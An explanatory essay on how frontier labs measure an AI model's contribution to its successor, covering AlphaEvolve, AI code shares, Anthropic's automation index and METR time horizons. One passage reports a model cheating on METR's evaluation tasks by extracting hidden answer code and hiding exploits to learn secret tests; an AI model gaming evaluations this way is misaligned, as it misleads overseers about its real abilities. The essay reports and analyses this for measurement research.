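# How much an AI model contributes to its successor, and how frontier labs try to measure it

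## How one model helps to make the next, and what can be measured

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now use those models in their own research. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the current model writes code, helps run experiments and prepares training data for the model that will replace it. Part of the next model's capability gain would therefore have come later, or not at all, without the current model. This part is the successor contribution. Nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on what the lab would have achieved without the current model.

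In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines than people can, and that those machines could design still better ones. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not follow if new ideas get harder to find or if one slow step holds up the rest. The labs take the possibility seriously enough to include it in their safety frameworks. These frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or effect at which the company calls for stronger safeguards. The labs report on these thresholds in system cards, the documents they publish with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks.

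### How a lab makes a model, and where the current one comes in

A language model is a network whose numerical settings, called weights, start with random values. In pretraining, the lab adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. In post-training, the lab turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. It trains the model on good examples, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab scores the attempts and strengthens whatever led to high scores. Before the final run, which produces the weights customers will use, researchers train many smaller or partial models to find out which data, network design and training recipe work best.

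Most of the computing power goes into that search. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest was experiment compute, used to try out ideas. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of models from outside the big labs, are similar.

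Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its Claude models, divides the work of developing AI into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more finely, into stages from the first idea to the analysis of results, and comments on what AI could do at each stage.

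The most familiar way a model helps to make its successor is by writing ordinary code. At Anthropic, engineers now mostly direct and review while Claude writes the code, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they enter the company's codebase.

Models also help to keep experiments running. A large training job runs on many machines and can fail in obscure ways. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude tested settings one by one until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, when the work would normally take two to three days, but it is a single example chosen by the company. Chan and colleagues note that there is still little data on how well AI systems help with training runs, though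 they find that such systems are already used to analyse results, for instance to plot them or to spot patterns across runs.

Ordinary code relies on kernels, small programs designed to carry out one operation on a chip as fast as the hardware allows. Training repeats these operations so often that speeding one up even slightly lowers the cost of the whole run.

Training data is different because the current model's output can go into its successor without a researcher handling it first. A model can write synthetic examples for the next one to learn from, and it can grade the next one's attempts during post-training. Chan and colleagues describe synthetic data as increasingly important in AI development.

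Models can also help with research ideas. Chan and colleagues point to an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), in some cases more accurately than human experts. Anthropic had Claude-based agents run a whole project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

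### AlphaEvolve: a contribution with a number attached

One lab has published a figure for how much its model contributed to its own training. The case is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it as an evolutionary loop. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it, and Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The system runs each changed program, scores it and stores it in a database. It draws on the database to write the next prompts, favouring programs that scored well while keeping enough variety to avoid getting stuck.

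Google's engineers used this loop to speed up a kernel for matrix multiplication, the core operation in neural networks, which they use to train Gemini. A chip handles a large multiplication by cutting it into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and other factors. Experts had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that minimised running time on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A new rule could not make the multiplication incorrect, because it only decides how to divide the work. To check that the rule worked beyond the examples used to find it, the team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, let AlphaEvolve optimise on half of them and tested the best rule on the rest.

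The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1 percent. A program that runs 23 percent faster needs about 19 percent less time, so a 1 percent overall saving implies that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time.

Several things had to be in place for that 1 percent to exist as a number:

- The change sat in one component, which engineers could swap while leaving everything else alone.
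- A clock could judge it.
- The experts' rule gave a ready comparison.
- Google knew how the kernel's speed feeds into the length of the whole run.

If any of these were missing, there would be no figure, and even in this case it covers only part of the help. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut kernel tuning from months of dedicated engineering to days. Google DeepMind's announcement gives "weeks" instead of months, a sign of how loosely people estimate time saved. The engineers spent the saved time on other work, and nobody has counted whatever that added to Gemini.

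AlphaEvolve also proposed a simplification to an arithmetic circuit in a coming TPU, and Google adopted it. But Novikov and colleagues report that other software, used later in the chip-design process, found the same improvement independently, so the chip would probably have been about as good without AlphaEvolve. A model's contribution to its successor depends on how much worse the result would have been without the model. In this case, that could be judged only because another tool happened to find the same improvement.

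The effects of most of a model's work in a lab are much harder to time than those of the tiling rule. Suppose Claude writes the code for forty experiments, thirty-nine fail, and the last leads a researcher to change the mix of training data. It is hard to say how much of the gain to credit to Claude. The failed experiments also helped, because they ruled things out. Without Claude, the researcher might have run the successful experiment first, or never run it. The new data mix also goes into the final run with dozens of other changes, some of which only work in combination. Experiments influence the final model through people's decisions, and no log records what those people would have decided without the experiments.

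Novikov and colleagues call the gains from this loop "moderate" and say they take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. The main limitation they name is that the method needs a problem with an automated evaluator. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure. According to this update, the system had become a regular tool in TPU design and had taken two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, work that had previously taken people months. The update also mentions work on synthetic data but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

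### Measures of progress

Whether 1 percent is a lot depends on how fast models improve anyway, and researchers measure that in a few different ways.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a better training method gets the same result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700, so algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold on this measure.

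Effective compute measures the combined effect of better methods and larger training runs. It equals A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. A lab that doubles its efficiency and triples its training compute has six times the effective compute, as if it had kept the old methods and used six times the training compute. Multiplying the two is a simplification, since some methods help only in very large runs.

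Two other measures describe what the finished model can do, rather than what it takes to produce it. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many benchmarks. The score is useful mainly for comparing models. For example, Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

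The time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For software tasks, Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that anyone could rely on it for a day's work.

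### Four quantities that people confuse

Public claims about AI speeding up AI research mix up four things:

- The share of work done by AI, for example the percentage of a lab's new code that a model wrote.
- Task speed-up: how much faster a given piece of work goes with AI than without it.
- Research uplift: the factor by which AI raises a lab's total research output, with its other resources held fixed.
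- Acceleration of progress: the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster per unit of calendar time than in a stated baseline period.

A large value for one of these implies very little about the others. An invented lab shows how far apart they can lie.

In 2024 this lab's researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments, reading results and talking to each other. By 2026 the lab's model writes 90 percent of the code, and coding takes a third as long. A task that took ten hours, five of them coding, now takes six hours and forty minutes, so each researcher gets 1.5 times as much done.

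But experiments also need chips, and AI has not given the lab more of them. Jobs wait in a queue, so the lab's total research output rises by a factor of only 1.2. Suppose that half of the lab's progress in 2024 came from research and half from larger training runs, and that training runs keep growing at the same pace. Only the research half speeds up, so capabilities improve 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.1 times as fast as in 2024. Progress that used to take twelve months now takes about eleven.

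This lab can truthfully say that AI writes 90 percent of its code, that AI has made coding three times as fast, that research uplift is 1.2 and that progress has accelerated by a tenth, though journalists will probably report the 90 percent figure.

In the invented example, each step is smaller than the last, and there is some reason to expect the same in real labs. Cunningham and colleagues observe that research output tends to rise less than the speed of the human tasks that AI helps with, because research needs more than human labour. But acceleration of progress can exceed research uplift, because labs also hire people and buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues also collect estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A lab whose staff has tripled would expect to move faster even without help from its own models.

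The share of work done by AI can also understate its contribution. AlphaEvolve also produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule is a few lines long, a tiny fraction of the company's code, but measurements after Google put it into use showed that it recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

Task speed-up can also mislead because AI changes what people choose to do. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic presents the fixes as an example of work that no one would have done without Claude. The company therefore gained the value of having the errors fixed, which may be well below the value of four years of an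 engineer's time.

For reasons like these, Chan and colleagues distinguish the extent of automation from the pace of AI progress and propose separate metrics for each. They think no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, so they recommend considering several together.

### Baseline, unit, and level against rate

Two careful people can look at the same lab and arrive at very different numbers because they made different choices at the start.

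Estimates differ in their baseline, which can be the lab's work without any AI, its work with the previous model, or its work in a fixed year such as 2024. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, with what they would produce without any AI model. For code merged per engineer, the company compares 2026 with 2024. Cunningham and colleagues consider how much more productive Anthropic's research would become if it moved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

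The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. If each of five successive models raises research output by 10 percent over the one before, the fifth has an uplift of 1.1 against the previous model and 1.61 against no AI at all. The previous-model baseline comes closest to the successor contribution, because a lab that lost its current model would go back to the one before it rather than to working by hand. Comparison with no AI measures how much AI has added in total, but it gets harder to make every year. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months, and someone in that position would find it hard to judge how long the job would take unaided. Comparison with a fixed year, such as 2024, can draw on real records, but it mixes AI's help with everything else that has changed since. It also leaves out some of AI's contribution, because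 people were already copying short pieces of code from chatbots by 2024.

The unit matters just as much, as AlphaEvolve's saving shows. Its tiling rule made a kernel 23 percent faster and shortened a training run by 1 percent. If training compute is counted in chip-hours, that is a 1 percent gain in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch index each time its training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. If better methods count for as much as more compute, the tiling rule was worth about 0.065 points, roughly a fifteenth of the distance between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The gain can also be converted into calendar time. In their own calculations, Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling of algorithmic efficiency every year, and at that rate a 1 percent gain takes a little over three days. At tenfold a year, one of the higher estimates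 they list, it takes about a day and a half.

Calendar time is probably the easiest of these to grasp, and it is what matters to anyone who has to prepare for the next model. But it requires an assumption about the normal pace of progress, which is uncertain and may already include AI's help. Index points don't require that assumption. They can show that a model gained ten points in a year, compared with five for earlier models, but because the scale has no natural zero, a score of 160 doesn't mean that a model is a third more capable than one with 120.

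Finally, a one-off gain in capability differs from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The tiling rule shortened Gemini's training once. Later runs may keep the benefit, but the rule will not take another 1 percent off next year's run. On a graph of capability against time, such a gain raises the line without changing its slope. A steady supply of similar gains would make the slope steeper. The line would keep bending upwards only if each new model brought more of these gains than the last, which is the case Good had in mind. The strict version is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even though no outside input, such as staff or chips, is growing.

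These are difficult to tell apart while they are happening. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than with others, resulting in "growth spurts". The bigger boosts should come where results are easy to check, which is also where AlphaEvolve works. Some of those areas have little room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses half of what the hardware can deliver can at most double in speed. In others, the parts of training that AI does not improve limit the gain. In their example, the total compute needed for training is the sum of what two processes need, so 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose both processes start out needing the same amount of compute and AI improves only the second. A tenfold improvement in A₂ then raises overall efficiency by a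 factor of about 1.8. All further improvement in A₂ can add at most another 10 percent. Someone measuring during the tenfold improvement would record a clear rise in the rate of progress, and would learn only afterwards that most of the available gain had already arrived.

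## Counting the work that AI does inside a lab

The share of work done by AI is the easiest of these quantities to obtain. A lab already keeps records of its code, computing jobs and much of its office conversation, so someone can use them to count the work AI did. Outsiders see only what the lab decides to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

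### How to build a count

Whoever does the counting has to make four decisions:

- Which unit to count. It could be lines of code, merged changes (edits that have entered the shared codebase), tasks or whole projects. Lines are easy to count. Projects are closer to what a lab cares about, but it completes few of them, and people and AI usually both have a hand in each.
- What "done by AI" means. Claude may have typed every line of a change that an engineer planned in detail, or an engineer may have typed in a fix that Claude worked out.
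- How much weight each unit gets, since some matter far more than others.
- How to check the labels, for instance by taking a sample and finding out who really did the work.

AI's share of the work is a weighted average. If wᵢ is the weight of item i, and aᵢ is the fraction of it that AI did (from 0 to 1), then AI's share is Σwᵢaᵢ / Σwᵢ. Counting lines of code gives every line the same weight.

The share of a lab's work credited to AI can vary widely depending on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a team finishes 20 tasks in a month. AI does 18 of them, each of which would take a person two hours. People do the other two, which take 80 hours each. AI has done 90 percent of the tasks if each counts equally, but only about 18 percent of the work if tasks are weighted by the hours they take a person (36 of 196).

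Weighting tasks by time seems fairer, but the team has to use the hours each task would take without AI. If it used the hours people actually spent, the 18 tasks would get almost no weight. The hours without AI have to be estimated, because there is no record of them. Time also doesn't measure importance. AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres was short but important, and one of the 18 small tasks might likewise matter more than both of the long ones. The ideal weight would be each task's effect on the next model, but a lab that knew this would already know the successor contribution and wouldn't need the count.

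### Shares of code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's leaders have also put the share at 90 percent or more, and The Decoder used "over 90" in its headline about the company's June account.

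Both numbers can be right, because the leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers the 80 percent figure conservative because its tracing software misses some of Claude's lines, and the other 20 percent includes code that was generated automatically by other programs, not written by people.

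The scripts and experimental code may be more relevant than production code to how much a model contributes to its successor. Researchers often test an idea with code they write for that one test and then abandon. Production code includes the software behind products such as claude.ai, which can improve without making the next model any better.

This problem is bigger at Google, which has many more products. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later gave figures of 50 percent (which Chan and colleagues cite from its parent company, Alphabet) and 75 percent. Much of that code is unrelated to Gemini. "New code" is also a different unit from Anthropic's lines of production code, so these percentages can't be used to rank the two companies.

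Percentages also hide how fast the ratio of AI-written to human-written code is changing. Each step between Google's three figures tripled that ratio, from a third to one to three, though the percentages look evenly spaced. Similarly, a rise from 80 to 90 percent takes the ratio from four to nine.

Anthropic's other code figure is the number of lines merged per engineer per day. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

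By mid-2026, an engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 to 90 percent of it, the rest was 0.8 to 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. This estimate is rough, because the two figures don't cover exactly the same code or period, and some of the remaining code is generated automatically. But Claude's code is about as large as the whole increase since 2024. AI can therefore write a very high share of the code while having replaced very little of the volume that humans used to write, and its contribution depends mostly on how useful the extra code is.

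### What happens when code is cheap

Some of that code, such as Claude's hundreds of API fixes at Anthropic, exists only because it takes so little effort to write. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* summarises a report on employment that Anthropic released as it prepared to list its shares. In one example, a sales representative used AI to build a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. Among non-technical employees, coding sessions with AI agents rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. Such work may be very useful for sales, but it is unlikely to contribute much to the next Claude.

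The employment report also compares growth in output per person across departments from December 2025 to May 2026. Code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose 5.1-fold. Data queries per scientist and contracts processed per legal employee both rose 3.1-fold, deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7-fold, and hires per recruiter rose 1.4-fold. An engineer with an agent can make as many commits as they like, but closing a deal requires a customer's agreement. Training a better model seems more like closing a deal, because making more commits doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well.

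To isolate the effect of coding agents, Anthropic's researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted them and compared them with 74 who didn't. The amount of code rose sharply after adoption. The comparison group makes it less likely that a company-wide change caused the rise, but keen adopters may still differ from their colleagues in other ways. The result is also still a measure of code volume.

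The volume of code has also grown outside Anthropic. The company notes that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. The world's software is unlikely to be improving 14 times as fast.

Even bad code raises the count, and merging a fix later raises it again. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026, though they didn't all agree. The company doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad the count. It still calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

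### Hours and computing power

Companies can also count the hours that go into the work instead of its output. According to Financial Express's account of the employment report, agents' working hours overtook human hours in March 2026. By August, agents directed by employees were working about six hours for every human hour, and 19 in the research organisations.

The value of an agent's hour varies widely with how people use the agent. A researcher can assign ten agents to the same bug and keep the first fix that works, which multiplies the agent hours by ten but still produces one fix.

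OpenAI says the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Inference means running a trained model, so the figure covers the computing power that OpenAI's coding models use when they work for its researchers. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. Without the starting value, a reader can't tell whether it rose from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

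Still, this figure has one advantage over lines of code. Research computing is scarce, and a chip running a coding agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so a lab that gives agents much more computing power presumably expects to benefit. But agents also use more computing power when they take longer over each task or run on larger models, so a hundredfold increase in their share doesn't mean they do a hundred times as much work.

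### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index is an attempt to measure how independently Claude works, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels:

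- AL0: AI plays no part.
- AL3: AI collaborates. It can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works fully autonomously. It finds the problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, all without a person.

Suppose a training run has slowed down. At AL3, a researcher tells Claude which logs to read and which settings to try, and looks at each result. At AL4, the researcher asks Claude to find the cause and fix it, then checks the fix. At AL5, Claude notices the slowdown by itself. Claude's search for the debugging flag that crashed Anthropic's training jobs would probably count as AL4.

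So "leads" means less here than in ordinary English. A person who leads a research project usually decides what it is about, but at AL4, Claude can take over most of a task after somebody else has decided that it is worth doing.

Anthropic used its own models to rate its work on this scale, based on internal records that included messages on Slack, its workplace chat system. In August 2026, 26 percent of the measured work was at AL4, compared with less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where a person still directs closely. No measured area had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 percent in March, which fits the February figure if little changed in between.

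Part of the steepness of this rise probably comes from the cut-off. If Claude's independence improves steadily, many tasks can stay just below AL4 for months without affecting the figure, then cross the line within a short time and raise the share sharply. Growth must slow later, as it must for the AL3 share now that it is above 90 percent. So an increase from 1 to 26 percent doesn't mean that Claude contributes 26 times as much.

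Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI work is risky. A rater from the same model family may overlook the same mistakes as the model that did the work, or may accept an agent's confident summary of its own work without checking it.

It is possible to work out how much such errors could matter. Let p be the true share of work at AL4. Suppose the rater recognises a fraction s of it and wrongly assigns a fraction f of all other work to AL4. The measured share is then

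s × p + f × (1 − p).

In February the measured share was below 1 percent, so f must also have been below 1 percent if the rater was better than chance (s larger than f). If the same rater applied the same standard in August, false alarms can explain at most one of the 26 points. This limit doesn't hold if f had grown by August, which is possible because many more tasks were probably close to the line between AL3 and AL4 by then, where mistakes are easiest. Anthropic could settle this by having people rate a random sample from both months without knowing the model's ratings.

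Anthropic also relies on Claude to judge Claude's work. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with a Claude judge deciding which sessions were successes. A separate test provides some evidence against simple favouritism. Anthropic picked 127 cases in which a human researcher's choice was already strong and asked a Claude judge to compare those choices with models' suggestions. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. But this test can't show whether a Claude judge would notice a flaw that Claude itself tends to miss.

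Another weakness is that a measure based on records may include more of the agents' work than of the people's. AI systems produce extensive logs of what they do, as Chan and colleagues note, while a conversation in a corridor leaves no trace.

Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly and let outside evaluators monitor it. It expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down. The August value appears to be the latest so far. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in early November co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a further report on the speed of progress within weeks. He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which contains an outside estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That is a large change,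 but much smaller than the jump in the index. Readers can't fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Other things a lab could count

Chan and colleagues recommend a wider set of metrics, some of which don't depend on the volume of output at all. Anthropic and OpenAI have released figures that come close to several of them:

| Metric | Closest figures from Anthropic or OpenAI |
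|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Anthropic's test, at every model release, of how much Claude can speed up training code |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | No trial, but Anthropic's comparison of 192 adopters with 74 non-adopters |
| Staff surveys | Anthropic's poll of 130 research employees |
| Researchers' time allocation | Only the ratio of agent hours to human hours at Anthropic |
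| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | Anthropic's finding that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents |
| Incidents in which AI subverts oversight | OpenAI's six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour |
| Researcher headcount | Only the share of technical employees at Anthropic, down from 61 to 56 percent in a year |
| Distribution of compute | Anthropic's figures for safety work; OpenAI's 100-fold growth in coding inference |
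| Capital share of research spending | None |

The list also includes the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and records of AI systems' permissions. Chan and colleagues think headcount, compute distribution and capital share are relatively easy for companies to track, and researchers' time is somewhat harder.

Unlike code counts, data on how researchers spend their time would show which work they have stopped doing. If they used to spend half the week coding and now spend a tenth of it, AI has taken over most of their coding, however many lines it writes. The data would also show where the saved time went. Anthropic has found that human review of code has become a bottleneck, so some of the saved time may go into reading what Claude wrote.

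The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to equipment, mainly computing power, rather than to people. A hypothetical lab that spends $2 billion on research staff and $8 billion on computing has a capital share of 80 percent. If AI replaces researchers, money should move from salaries to computing, which would raise the share. But the share also rises if the lab pays for a larger training run, and it falls if competitors drive up salaries. Outsiders would learn more if the lab also reported how much of its computing goes to AI agents.

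Headcount has similar problems, since a lab can automate a lot of work and still hire. Who it hires may be more revealing. Junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's technical hires, and Financial Express reports that around a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. An employee costs more than a line of code, so hiring decisions are better evidence of what managers believe Claude can do. The evidence is still indirect, because a company that has become famous and rich can also attract more experienced people.

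Anthropic's compute figures cover a single week in July 2026. Safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research, and about 12 percent of the portion used by AI to do research. The Business Times explains that Anthropic counted computing as capabilities work when it served safety and capabilities equally, so the true safety shares may be higher. The figures are some indication of the company's priorities, but very little indication of how much Claude contributes to its successor.

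Little of this is public, partly because of commercial secrecy. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might then publish industry-wide totals. For now, outsiders can estimate headcount and compute distribution from public sources.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers instead compare their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text on average. Lower values are better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Writing more code doesn't improve this number unless the code leads to a better model. But perplexity also falls when a lab buys more chips or hires better researchers, so it can't show on its own how much of the improvement came from AI.

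## Testing models on AI research tasks

Perplexity scores and code counts reflect everything a lab does, including the work of its people. To test the model separately, evaluators give it an AI research task, let it work alone and compare its result with what people achieved on the same task. Once a model is public, outsiders can run such tests without access to the lab's records.

A test measures a model's ability, which is only indirect evidence of how much the model contributes to its successor. If a model can't do some kind of research by itself, it can't be doing that research for the lab without human help. Ability alone isn't enough for a contribution, because the lab also has to use the model for that research, pay for it, and get results that improve the next model.

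### How to build a research test

Every test of this kind needs a task, a human baseline, a budget and a scoring rule. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR chose these for its time horizons. The suite has over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to try the task and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and keeps it working step by step.

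The people in METR's baseline are new to the task, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. A "two-hour task" may take much less than two hours for lab staff working on their own code.

The budget is hard to set because an agent can keep spending. METR (2026) compares two solutions in a note on scoring models. A tester can report the score at a very high level of spending, which works only if the score eventually stops rising. The tester can instead fix a score and report the cost of reaching it, but this gives no number for a model that never reaches that score.

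Several well-known benchmarks share this basic design. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them. RE-Bench, which Google DeepMind also uses in its safety decisions, has seven research-engineering problems that agents and human experts attempt under time limits. MLE-bench has 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model, and uses the human leaderboard as its baseline. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate published machine-learning papers.

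In the original results of RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025), agents did better than people under short time limits but worse under long ones. Models have improved so much since then that those scores are now only of historical interest.

Such benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that models solve nearly everything in them and a better model scores no higher than a worse one. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Models managed this about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that they saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Scores often level off below 100 percent because some of the remaining problems are ambiguous or impossible, so when strong models cluster just below a perfect score, the benchmark may be saturated.

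### Time horizons, and what to do about cheating

A time horizon has no maximum score, which should make it last longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to an agent's results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. At t = h the formula gives one half. With h = 12 hours and b = 1, the model should succeed 80 percent of the time on three-hour tasks and 20 percent of the time on 48-hour tasks.

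A model's success rate can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who gives such a model a two-hour job therefore often doesn't face even odds, because the model may reliably succeed or reliably fail at that particular job.

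The method also needs tasks longer than the horizon it is measuring. By May 2026, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. Because the suite has so few tasks that long, a handful of runs can change the result greatly, as became clear when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests used for scoring. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

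| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated are flawed. Counting them as failures may make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Discarding them removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes rewards the model for finding the answer key, which is no use in research because there is no answer key to find.

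METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, so the most prominent test of research ability didn't settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. METR still concluded that the model couldn't, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, the long-term trend, and what it already believed about models of that generation.

In November 2026 METR published a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish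 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### What a dollar buys in the NanoGPT speedrun

Much AI research aims to make something faster or cheaper, and a pass-or-fail result is a crude measure of that. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure for such problems called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

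METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024 the record has fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest is a miniature version of pretraining, and some of its ideas have spread, including Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training that was new in this contest and is now widely used. METR (2026) noted that by April 2026 the leaderboard credited four recent records to AI agents.

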